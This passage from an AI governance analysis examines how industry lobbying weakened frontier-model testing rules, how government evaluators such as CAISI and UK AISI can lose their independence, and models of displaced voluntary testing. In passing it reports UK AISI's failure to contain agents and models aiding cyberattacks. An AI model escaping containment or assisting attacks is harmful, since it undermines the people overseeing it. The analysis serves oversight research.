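The requirement for independent testing was weakened less. The final Code keeps it, with two exceptions, and is stricter on this point than either SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act.

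| Clause | Before | After | Evidence of who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Duties moved to an existing agency | Anthropic's letter asked for abolition |
| SB 1047: describing tests | Before training | Before release | Anthropic's letter objected to the earlier timing |
| SB 1047: rules for auditors | Guidance | Binding | Anthropic objected to the change |
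| SB 53: audits | Every year from 2030 | None | "Opposition concerns", no group named |
| SB 53: outside testers | Disclose time, access and constraints | Disclose extent of involvement | Part of the same narrowing |
| RAISE Act: dangerous models | Ban on deployment | No ban | Governor negotiated; companies had lobbied |
| EU Code: discrimination risk | Must assess | May consider | Companies had access; no direct evidence |

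### Higher thresholds and later dates

A company that cannot remove a testing rule can try to make it apply to fewer developers. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing threshold at which a model counts as advanced and widening the exemption for open-source models.

In California, the July 2025 amendments applied SB 53's main duties to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups. By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, a change the committee also attributes to the opposition. A company with revenue of $300 million that trained a model above the computing threshold would have moved from the full set of duties to a much shorter transparency report. The higher revenue threshold leaves a gap because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's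 revenue, although few companies can afford to train such a model without large revenue or wealthy investors.

The opposition also got the maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules. SB 1047 would have allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but they could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is at least $10 million for the models it covered.

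Delaying an audit requirement can be reasonable. There were few qualified AI auditors in 2025, and requiring every developer to hire one immediately might have produced superficial audits. But a requirement that starts in five years is also easy to remove because nobody depends on it yet, as with SB 53's audit requirement, which lasted less than two months.

Companies can also delay a rule by calling for more evidence. Tran and colleagues note that businesses call for "evidence-based policymaking" while citing relatively little evidence in their own comments, and suspect that this call may be a way to put off regulation. Only one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned deliberate obstruction, saying that some companies might be stalling the bodies that write technical standards for AI.

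### Preemption

SB 53 itself stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, another change made in response to the opposition. This probably has little effect on testing, because few cities could evaluate a frontier model, but it shows how a weak state law can also prevent stronger local rules.

The larger dispute is over whether the federal government should block state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them. A president cannot cancel a state's law by executive order, though Birhane and colleagues describe this order as a ban.

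A reasonable argument for one national rule is that developers release the same model in every state, so fifty different tests would waste the time of scarce experts. The effect on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress barred states from requiring audits and required none itself, the public would lose a check on developers, but preemption could improve safety if Congress set a national testing requirement stronger than SB 53.

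### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU about all digital policy, not only AI.

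Some of the election money now comes from rival AI interests. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours a single national policy and light regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than 12 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

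On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Spending on both sides makes legislators less likely to hear only one view from the industry. They still may not hear the public's view, because Anthropic has its own commercial interests and groups without an AI company's backing are unlikely to match these sums. The totals also don't measure influence, because a donor may support a candidate who already agrees with it, and a legislator may soften a bill for fear of a campaign that never happens.

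### Whether large companies want costly tests

The opposite worry is that leading AI companies will support expensive testing rules to keep out smaller competitors, as Stigler's theory predicts. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes this argument using economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegally. In the AI version, sincere safety advocates campaign for strict rules, and large developers support those rules because smaller rivals will struggle with the cost.

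Large AI companies have an incentive to shape evaluation rules in their own favor. R Street notes that competition among AI developers is intense, that several newcomers have matched the leaders, and that large companies have already paid for lobbyists. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little while forcing competitors to catch up. Anthropic's 2024 letter partly fits this description. In it, Anthropic called its own framework a reasonable burden for any company able to train a model costing over $100 million, and proposed that every such company should have one.

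But the history of the clauses fits the weak-rule pattern much better. Outside audits were among the most expensive requirements in either California bill, so a company hoping to burden its rivals should have welcomed them. Anthropic instead listed them among its concerns in 2024, and the industry got them removed in 2025. Higher revenue thresholds and lower fines don't keep small rivals out either. Only three of the experts in the 2024 interviews mentioned the use of AI policy to affect competition, and one said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

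The pattern could change if a future law applied costly tests to much smaller developers, or if companies that now resist audits came to support them after paying to set up their own. R Street's argument is a good reason to check who would bear the cost of a testing rule, but R Street identifies no AI testing requirement that a large developer inserted to exclude its competitors.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to classify. The law required little that was new from the company, which already published a safety framework and system cards. It required more from developers that disclosed less, which helped Anthropic commercially and probably helped the public too. The committee did not list Anthropic as a supporter in July but did in September 2025, after the audit requirement had been removed. The audits may have been an obstacle, or the company may simply have taken until September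 to decide.

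## How a government evaluator can lose its independence

Lobbying can weaken a testing rule before it becomes law. Once a public body is testing models, companies can also influence its tests and reports through the information they supply, the access they grant, the people they employ and the tests they sell. The body's political superiors can influence its work by giving orders.

### What testers need from companies

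A government tester learns much of what it knows about an unreleased model from the developer. The developer chooses which version to hand over and may leave out the model's training history or the results of the developer's own tests. If the tester unknowingly gets a weaker version than the one customers will use, its report will understate the danger.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that outside evaluators, including national AI safety institutes, often get more limited access than a company's own team. The paper proposes counting the hours experts spend attacking a model, weighted as follows and added up across all of them:

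weighted hours = hours × independence × access

Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and access only through its public interface has a weight of 0.2. A fully independent government team that spent 500 hours on the public interface would score 100, and the same team with full access would score 500. Mehta says the access weights are placeholders, so the scores only illustrate how counting hours alone can mislead.

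A tester that needs a company's consent might soften its report, or hold back a finding until after the launch, to keep its access to the next model. Outsiders would rarely find out, because a finding that nobody writes up leaves no public record. Access can also depend on another government. Washington, for example, reportedly asked two companies not to share their new models with AISI.

Staff movement is harder to judge, because many of the people best able to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. A former employee knows where a company's own tests are weak, but may share its view of which risks matter. A tester who hopes to work for a developer later may describe a borderline result too favourably. In July 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was head of AI safety at the US testing centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency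 we need* describes the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. There is no public evidence that Christiano's background has biased its tests.

### DualChem, a test built with Scale AI

A contractor that writes a test can influence which questions it includes and what counts as a good answer. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, which builds evaluation tools for companies and governments, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 questions, curated by experts and reviewed by evaluators with PhD-level knowledge. The questions cover realistic tasks that could serve a good or harmful purpose, such as synthesising a protein.

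Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

Scale has a commercial interest in this work. Its head of policy said it could build such tests "over and over again" in any area the government cares about. Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in 2025. A supplier in that position could favour skills that Meta's models are good at, or leak questions to Meta. There is no evidence that Scale did either, and its results are unflattering to the models it tested.

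Scale says that the idea for the partnership came out of its early dealings with the centre, but that the government chose chemistry as the subject. This is industry influence, but capture also requires a result against the public interest, and a new chemistry test that models have not seen before is probably useful. An outside check of the questions would make the test easier to trust.

### New priorities and a four-day director

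Political superiors can choose an evaluator's leaders, decide which risks its staff study and stop its reports. All three have happened at the US centre since 2025.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. According to Mehta, the centre's new remit emphasised standards and innovation, and its evaluations focused on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks.

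The change suited companies that wanted lighter regulation, but there is little public evidence that they asked for it. It is also hard to say whether it harmed the public, since a small centre may do better work if it covers fewer risks. Elected governments are entitled to set new priorities, and Lutnick announced these openly, so this was fairly ordinary political control.

In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign four days after he became CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the administration's feud with the company led to his removal.

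The government was in open dispute with Anthropic, a company whose models it tested. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and a senior official there reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite comments from Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. A harsh government report on an Anthropic model could therefore look like retaliation even if the testing was sound, and the government might never publish a favourable one.

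A former Anthropic researcher judging Anthropic's models was a legitimate concern. But removal was not the only option, because federal ethics rules can require officials to step aside from matters involving a recent employer. Christiano's OpenAI background did not disqualify him from a senior technical post. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still asking for the specific justification for the removal in an August letter to Lutnick.

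CAISI lost an expert leader, and according to the reports, the White House was responsible for the removal, not a rival company. The removal is therefore better evidence of political control than of regulatory capture.

### When the public reports stopped

The White House began to restrict CAISI's public work in May. A week after the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the details from its website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

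*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times in June, explained the removal. According to people familiar with the matter, White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed Executive Order 14409. President Trump signed the order on 2 June. By the following week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order.

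That report settles the date of the halt, which some accounts place in August. Those accounts probably confuse the halt with Congress's questions about it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article, says that Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped, and Khanna wrote his letter that month. But the questions had begun by 30 June, when Republican Senator Ted Budd sent a letter that his office included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

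CAISI still published some work after the order to stop. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which examined a model from Moonshot AI, also a Chinese company. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

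Both reports were about Chinese models, so officials seem to have made an exception, or the order never covered them. In late 2024, under its original name, CAISI had published joint reports with AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its later reports on individual models, such as its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, were mostly about Chinese ones, and the halt strengthened that tendency.

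Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. Its key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, but do not mention censorship.

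The government said it stopped the centre from publishing so that it could implement the executive order, and it was also concerned about national security. Some secrecy about models' hacking skills is reasonable, but implementing an order is a temporary reason and becomes less convincing with time. The White House said in August that it had finished the testing framework the order required, yet in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing.

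The industry influence that reporters have documented mostly supported CAISI. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for more resources for the centre. OpenAI had its own reasons for this, since it already had a working relationship with CAISI, while security agencies might delay its releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment.

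American developers may still benefit if CAISI publicly criticises Chinese models but not theirs. This would harm the public if it hid serious defects in American models. But a benefit to companies doesn't prove that they caused the halt, which on the present evidence was an act of political control.

### A tester with little influence

In June, the government also showed how little CAISI's findings counted in its decisions when it forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A senior official said the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three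 Months*.

CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations seemed to have little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The business leaders' involvement makes industry influence more plausible here than in the publication halt. But it is unclear what they wanted, so nobody can yet say whether they made the decision better or worse.

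Chris Fall, Burns's successor, resigned in July after three months. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out, while the Commerce Department confirmed only that he was stepping down. The administration gave no reason, so his departure isn't good evidence of either industry influence or political control. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the centre's acting director, and it still had no permanent leader in November. CAISI was also not listed as a participant in Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity initiative the White House launched in July.

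The center was renamed CAISSI in autumn. President Trump had directed the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The new name alone did not change any known test or benefit any particular company.

Who the evaluator reports to matters more. On 12 October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

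On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

This is also political control, though its effect on testing is unknown. None of these accounts describes officials changing a test result, but an informal arrangement makes such a change harder to trace because there may be no written record of who gave an instruction.

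### The British institute

AISI's remit changed in a similar way four months before CAISI's. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

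The new remit was a political choice that ministers announced and explained. There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for it, but the timing shows how a government can want a company's help while testing its products. A minister who hopes a developer will invest may not welcome a report that embarrasses the company.

AISI also recruits from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist in 2025, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That role gives the institute a voice in government that CAISI lacks, but it brings a senior tester close to political leaders, which is one of the worries about CAISI's move towards the White House.

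Despite these ties, AISI has published findings that developers would not have advertised. It reported GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks even though it needs OpenAI's consent to test later models before release. It also disclosed its own failure to contain agents in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and its narrowing is unwelcome news for companies that sell closed models.

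Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Part of the explanation is AISI's larger budget, estimated at almost six to eight times CAISI's. CAISI may also have reported flaws privately, so the cards are better evidence that AISI found flaws than that CAISI found none.

AISI's independence still depends heavily on custom. No statute protects it, so ministers could replace its leaders or stop its reports, much as the White House did with CAISI.

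### What protections would cost

Each of the protections below would block only some forms of pressure.

| Protection | Route it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Political direction, in part | The remit becomes harder to update |
| Legal right of access | Dependence on company information; access as a favour | Companies may share only what the law requires |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Political direction through dismissal | A poor director is harder to remove |
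| Protected funding | Political direction through budget cuts; reliance on contractors | Legislators have less control over waste |
| Duty to publish | Softened findings; political suppression | Details may help attackers |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff movement | Experts may not apply |
| Disclosure of contractors' clients and owners | Tests biased by commercial interests | Fewer companies may bid |

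H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law, making it harder for a president to close the centre. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Five Democratic senators argued in August that frontier evaluation needs a statutory framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They worried that sudden restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) asked the administration to explain the process and standards behind its decisions. But a statute that only establishes a centre would not prevent officials from ignoring its results. Lobbyists could also weaken the statute's text, as they did with the audits in SB 53.

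A legal right of access would address two of the ways an evaluator can lose its independence, because testers could insist on seeing relevant records and would not need to keep a company happy. The EU already has such a power. But CAISI now gets model versions with reduced safeguards because companies cooperate, and a company forced to give access might have its lawyers work out the minimum it must provide. More access also means the government has more secrets to guard.

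A fixed term might have protected Burns, but American courts could weaken that protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped presidents from dismissing the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. CAISI's director has far less power, so the same reasoning might not apply. A fixed term would also not prevent informal instructions to staff.

The centre received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026. H.R. 9363 would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A larger budget would let staff write more of their own tests, but it would protect their independence only if officials could not easily cut it after an unwelcome finding. Funding guaranteed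 for several years might therefore be worth more than a larger sum for a single year.

A duty to publish would have applied most directly to the June halt. Budd asked for CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible", which lets officials decide that very little is possible. Existing transparency law has not solved the problem. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A more enforceable duty could set a deadline for publishing a few basic facts, such as the model's name, the testers' access and whether the company fixed the defects they found. Technical details that would help an attacker could stay secret.

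Cooling-off periods have the most obvious drawback. Kratsios told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants talented people to come for "tours of duty", which suggests that many would later return to industry. A rule that barred them from working for a developer for two years after leaving government would discourage them from joining.

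Recusal is less restrictive, because staff can keep their jobs while staying out of decisions about a former employer. Mehta proposes it for company experts who join groups responding to AI risks. But at a centre as small as CAISSI, a few recusals could leave nobody qualified to run a difficult test of a major developer's model. A larger staff would make the rule easier to follow.

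## When adding government rules makes models less safe

A testing rule that companies have weakened may still protect the public better than no rule. It leaves the public worse off only if companies respond by doing less voluntary testing, which is called displacement.

### What a lobbied government chooses

A small calculation shows why displacement matters. It is an illustration with hypothetical numbers, not an estimate for AI.

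Let s be the amount of testing that a rule requires. The public's welfare from that testing is:

bs − s²/2

Here b is the benefit of each unit of testing, and s²/2 stands for costs such as delayed releases, which grow faster as the rule gets stricter. Complying costs the industry cs. A lobbied government cares about the industry's cost as well as the public's welfare, so it chooses s to maximise:

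a(bs − s²/2) − cs

The weight a shows how much the government values welfare compared with the industry's cost, and successful lobbying lowers it. A slightly stricter rule adds welfare at the rate a(b − s) and industry cost at the rate c. The government stops where the two are equal, so:

s = b − c/a

Suppose b is 10 and c is 4. A government that ignored the industry would require 10 units of testing. When a is 1, the government requires 6 units, and when a is 0.5, it requires only 2.

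Suppose companies already do 5 units voluntarily, for a welfare of 37.5. A rule of 6 raises welfare to 42, but a rule of 2 lowers it to 18 if companies drop to the legal minimum. If they do drop to the minimum, the combined regime is worse than company testing alone whenever a is below 0.8, because the rule then requires fewer than 5 units. If companies keep up their voluntary effort, a rule of 2 changes nothing, and the combined regime is never worse, apart from the cost of running it.

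In Moss and Carpenter's terms, the rule of 6 is weak capture because it is well short of the ideal 10 but better than no rule. The rule of 2 is strong capture only if displacement occurs.

The amount of voluntary testing also matters. The rule would do harm if a were below 0.5 when companies voluntarily did 2 units, or below 2 when they did 8. A weak rule is therefore most dangerous when it applies to companies that already test well. The same rule of 2 could lower testing at a company that does 5 units and raise it at one that does none. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that the AI industry has both careful and careless companies, so the overall effect would depend on whose models were more dangerous.

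### Adding a public tester

A government can also test models itself, which may make up for some displacement. Suppose a model has 100 serious defects, and the company finds 60 of them when it tests alone. A public tester has a 20% chance of finding any given defect, whether or not the company finds it.

If the company keeps up its effort, it finds 60 defects and misses 40. The public tester finds 8 of those 40, for a total of 68. If the company slackens and finds only 45, it misses 55. The public tester finds 11 of those, for a total of 56, which is fewer than the 60 the company originally found on its own.

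If p is the company's detection rate and g is the government's, then:

combined detection = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − g)

The company's break-even detection rate is 50%. At that rate, the public tester finds 10 of the 50 defects that the company misses, which brings the total found back to 60. If the company detects less than that, adding the public tester makes detection worse.

This calculation assumes that the two testers' successes are unrelated. In practice, a defect that is easy for one tester to find is often easy for the other, especially if they use similar tests. Suppose the slackened company also finds 15 of the public tester's 20 defects. The public tester then adds only 5, and the total falls to 50. If the public tester finds nothing that the company misses, the total is 45 and any slackening does harm.

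A small public tester is most useful when it tests for problems that companies don't test for. CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that OpenAI had missed. Repeating a company's tests can still show whether the company reported its results honestly, but it is less likely to find new flaws.

The combined regime could still deal with more defects than the company alone if it acts on a larger share of those it finds. If the company working alone acts on 80% of the 60 defects it finds, it deals with 48. A combined regime that finds 56 would have to act on about 86% of them to match that, which would be easier for a public body that can restrict a model than for AISI or CAISI.

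### Why companies might test less

A company could cut its testing without any new rule, so a rule displaces testing only if it weakens one of the company's reasons for testing or takes away its means to test.

A rule can give the public false assurance. Customers, investors and journalists may relax once they hear that a government tests models, and a company then gains less from being visibly careful. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) studies a similar problem with people who might defraud their clients. Clients can punish suspected fraud by damaging someone's reputation, or can rely on investigations, which are more precise but expensive. The threat of investigations by the industry's own body can make clients worse off, because it crowds out reputational penalties. A weak government tester might have the same effect if people overestimated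 it. Publishing what the tests cover would help, which is another reason the halt to CAISI's reports is harmful.

After an accident, a company that has met an official standard can also argue in court that it took reasonable care. If courts usually accept that argument, testing beyond the standard does less to protect the company from lawsuits. It may even increase the company's legal risk by creating a record of defects it knew about and did not fix. Legislators can limit this effect by stating in the law that compliance is not a complete defence.

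Preemption weakens a different motive for voluntary testing. If a weak national law bars states from setting stricter rules, companies have less reason to impress state legislators in order to head those rules off. Preemption also causes a loss even when companies keep up their voluntary effort. In the illustration, if a state would have required 6 units of testing and the national law requires 2, the public gets only 5.

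Finally, a rule can divert staff from testing to paperwork. Suppose a company has 20 evaluators who each find three defects. If five of them write reports for the government full-time instead, the company finds 45 defects rather than 60. The company could hire more people, but experienced evaluators are scarce. Rules that accept documents a company already produces, as SB 53 does with system cards, should divert less staff time. Some paperwork also improves testing, because evaluators may notice a gap when they have to write down why a safeguard is good enough.

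### A weak rule on downstream companies

Displacement can also happen between companies, when a rule on one company lets another do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an upstream developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a downstream company that adapts it, for example for hospitals.

The game has four steps:

1. The government announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies.
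2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The upstream developer chooses how safe to make its model.
4. The downstream company decides how much safety to add.

In the simplest version, revenue is r times the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by a cost parameter. Either company can walk away, and then both get nothing.

Take a hypothetical case in which the companies split the revenue equally, r is 4 and both cost parameters are 1. If x is the safety the upstream developer provides and y is the final level, the payoffs are:

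upstream payoff = 2y − x²

downstream payoff = 2y − (y − x)²

With no rule, each company adds 1 unit of safety. The final level is 2 and both companies have a payoff of 3.

Now the government imposes a safety floor of 1.6 on the downstream company alone, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6. The upstream developer knows that its partner must reach 1.6 even without its help, so it invests nothing. The downstream company still complies because it does better that way than by walking away. The upstream developer's payoff rises to 3.2 because it has no costs, and the downstream company's falls to 0.64.

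In this example, any downstream floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the model less safe. If the floor is below 1.5, the upstream developer earns more by investing as before. At 2 or above, the law requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided anyway.

A floor on both companies solves the problem.

| Floors | Upstream safety | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
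| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Downstream 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Upstream 0.5, downstream 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Upstream 1.2, downstream 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| Downstream 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |

Requiring the upstream developer to invest at least 0.5 units, half of what it would invest voluntarily, is enough to restore the original result. If the developer invested only that minimum, its payoff would be 2.95, so it goes back to investing 1 unit and earning 3.

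Floors of 1.2 for the upstream developer and 2.4 for the downstream company make the product safer and raise both companies' payoffs. The companies could not reach these levels by agreement alone. If the upstream developer provided 1.2 with no law in place, the downstream company would stop at 2.2, because that would give it a payoff of 3.4 instead of 3.36. The upstream developer would end up with 2.96, less than the 3 it started with. The law makes each company's promise credible to the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

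Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak downstream floor makes the model less safe whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the upstream developer gets a larger share. They also simulated 49,686 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Floors reduced safety in some of these games too, mainly when they were set just below the unregulated level of safety.

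The paper does not model evaluation or lobbying. It assumes that penalties are severe enough to make companies obey the safety floors, and that no one needs to test a product to know how safe it is. But the payoffs suggest that an upstream developer would lobby to keep its own model exempt, since it earns 4.76 under a strict floor on its customers alone and 3.36 when the law also covers its model. Industry support for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves is therefore weak evidence of concern for safety.

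The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 put duties on the developers of the most powerful models, so they are less likely to backfire in this way than a law that regulates only how models are used.

### A supply chain in which weak rules do no harm

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain, in which one AI provider serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. The result is more reassuring. In this model, minimum safety levels for the provider or its customers never reduce total investment in safety.

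Tsoy says that backfiring occurs in the earlier model because that model uses simple quadratic costs and does not directly represent competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the upstream developer agrees on its share of revenue before it invests, so it keeps that share even if it leaves the safety work to its partner. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. If it skimps on safety, its customers have to spend more on safety themselves and will pay less for the model.

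The model does include displacement. Suppose a travel agency wants the equivalent of 10 units of safety training, and the provider supplies 4. The agency adds 6. If a rule makes the provider supply 7, the agency adds only 3 and the total stays at 10. If the rule requires 12, the agency adds nothing and the total rises to 12. In this model, displacement can cancel a rule's benefit but cannot lower the total. The total would fall only if companies cut back by more than the rule adds, as in the example where the company's detection fell by 15 points and the public tester recovered only 11.

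Agencies invest in safety because accidents cost them money, so a legal shield could reduce that investment. Tsoy's formula also gives a way to estimate by how much. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, the best amount of data rises with the square root of that cost. A shield that halved what accidents cost an agency would therefore reduce its investment target by about 29%. Tsoy describes the reverse case, in which higher fines for accidents lead to more investment.

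This result depends on perfect enforcement. It also covers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, not catastrophic risks. Companies have weaker commercial reasons to prevent catastrophes, so the model is little help in predicting whether rules would weaken tests for dangerous capabilities. In the model, strict rules also reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

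### Voluntary effort under the threat of law

Both of these models start with an existing rule, while an older group of models covers how companies behave when a rule is only a possibility. This matters when comparing regimes because some of the effort companies make under an industry-only regime may come from fear of a government-led one.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which consumers have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Companies can deter them by voluntarily doing enough that a political campaign no longer seems worth the trouble. Toxic emissions data fit the theory, since companies cut releases more when the threat of regulation grew.

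If AI companies test their models voluntarily partly to keep legislators satisfied, a weak law could do more harm than its text suggests. Once it passes, legislators may turn to other problems, and companies may test less as the threat of stricter rules fades. A law with a review date, or one that lets officials tighten the tests later, would preserve some of that threat.

However, voluntary effort does not always benefit the public. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, model a company that can reduce its pollution before it negotiates with a regulator. If the talks fail, the regulator asks legislators for a binding rule, and the harder it pushes, the more likely they are to pass one. Pushing takes resources, so the regulator pushes less when the company has already cut some of its pollution.

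This hypothetical example uses the same welfare curve as before, with b = 10. Doing q units costs the company q²/2, and the effort to get a law passed with probability p costs the regulator 50p². If the company does nothing in advance, the regulator works hard enough to have a 50% chance of passing a law that requires 10 units. The company's expected cost is then 25, so it would agree to at most 7.1 units in negotiations. If the company first does 3.5 units voluntarily, the chance of a law falls to 21%, and the company would agree to at most about 5.5 units.

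The table shows welfare after the regulator's costs, assuming that the regulator gets the best deal the company would accept.

| Regulator's options | Company does nothing first | Company does 3.5 units first |
|---|---|---|
| Law only | 12.5 | 31 |
| Voluntary agreement, or law if talks fail | 46 | 40 |

Voluntary effort helps when the regulator can only ask for a law, because the company's contribution is certain but the law might not pass. It does harm when the regulator can negotiate, because it weakens the legislative threat that makes the company agree to do more. Fleckinger and Glachant get similar results when the company also lobbies legislators against the law. In another version of the model, where the regulator can influence how strict the law will be but not its chance of passing, voluntary effort makes no difference to welfare.

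American and British officials rely on voluntary agreements to test AI models, so the lower row may be closer to their situation. A developer with a respected safety framework may find it easier to refuse deeper access, because legislators see less need to require that access by law. But in this example, the public is still better off with the option of an agreement than with a law alone.

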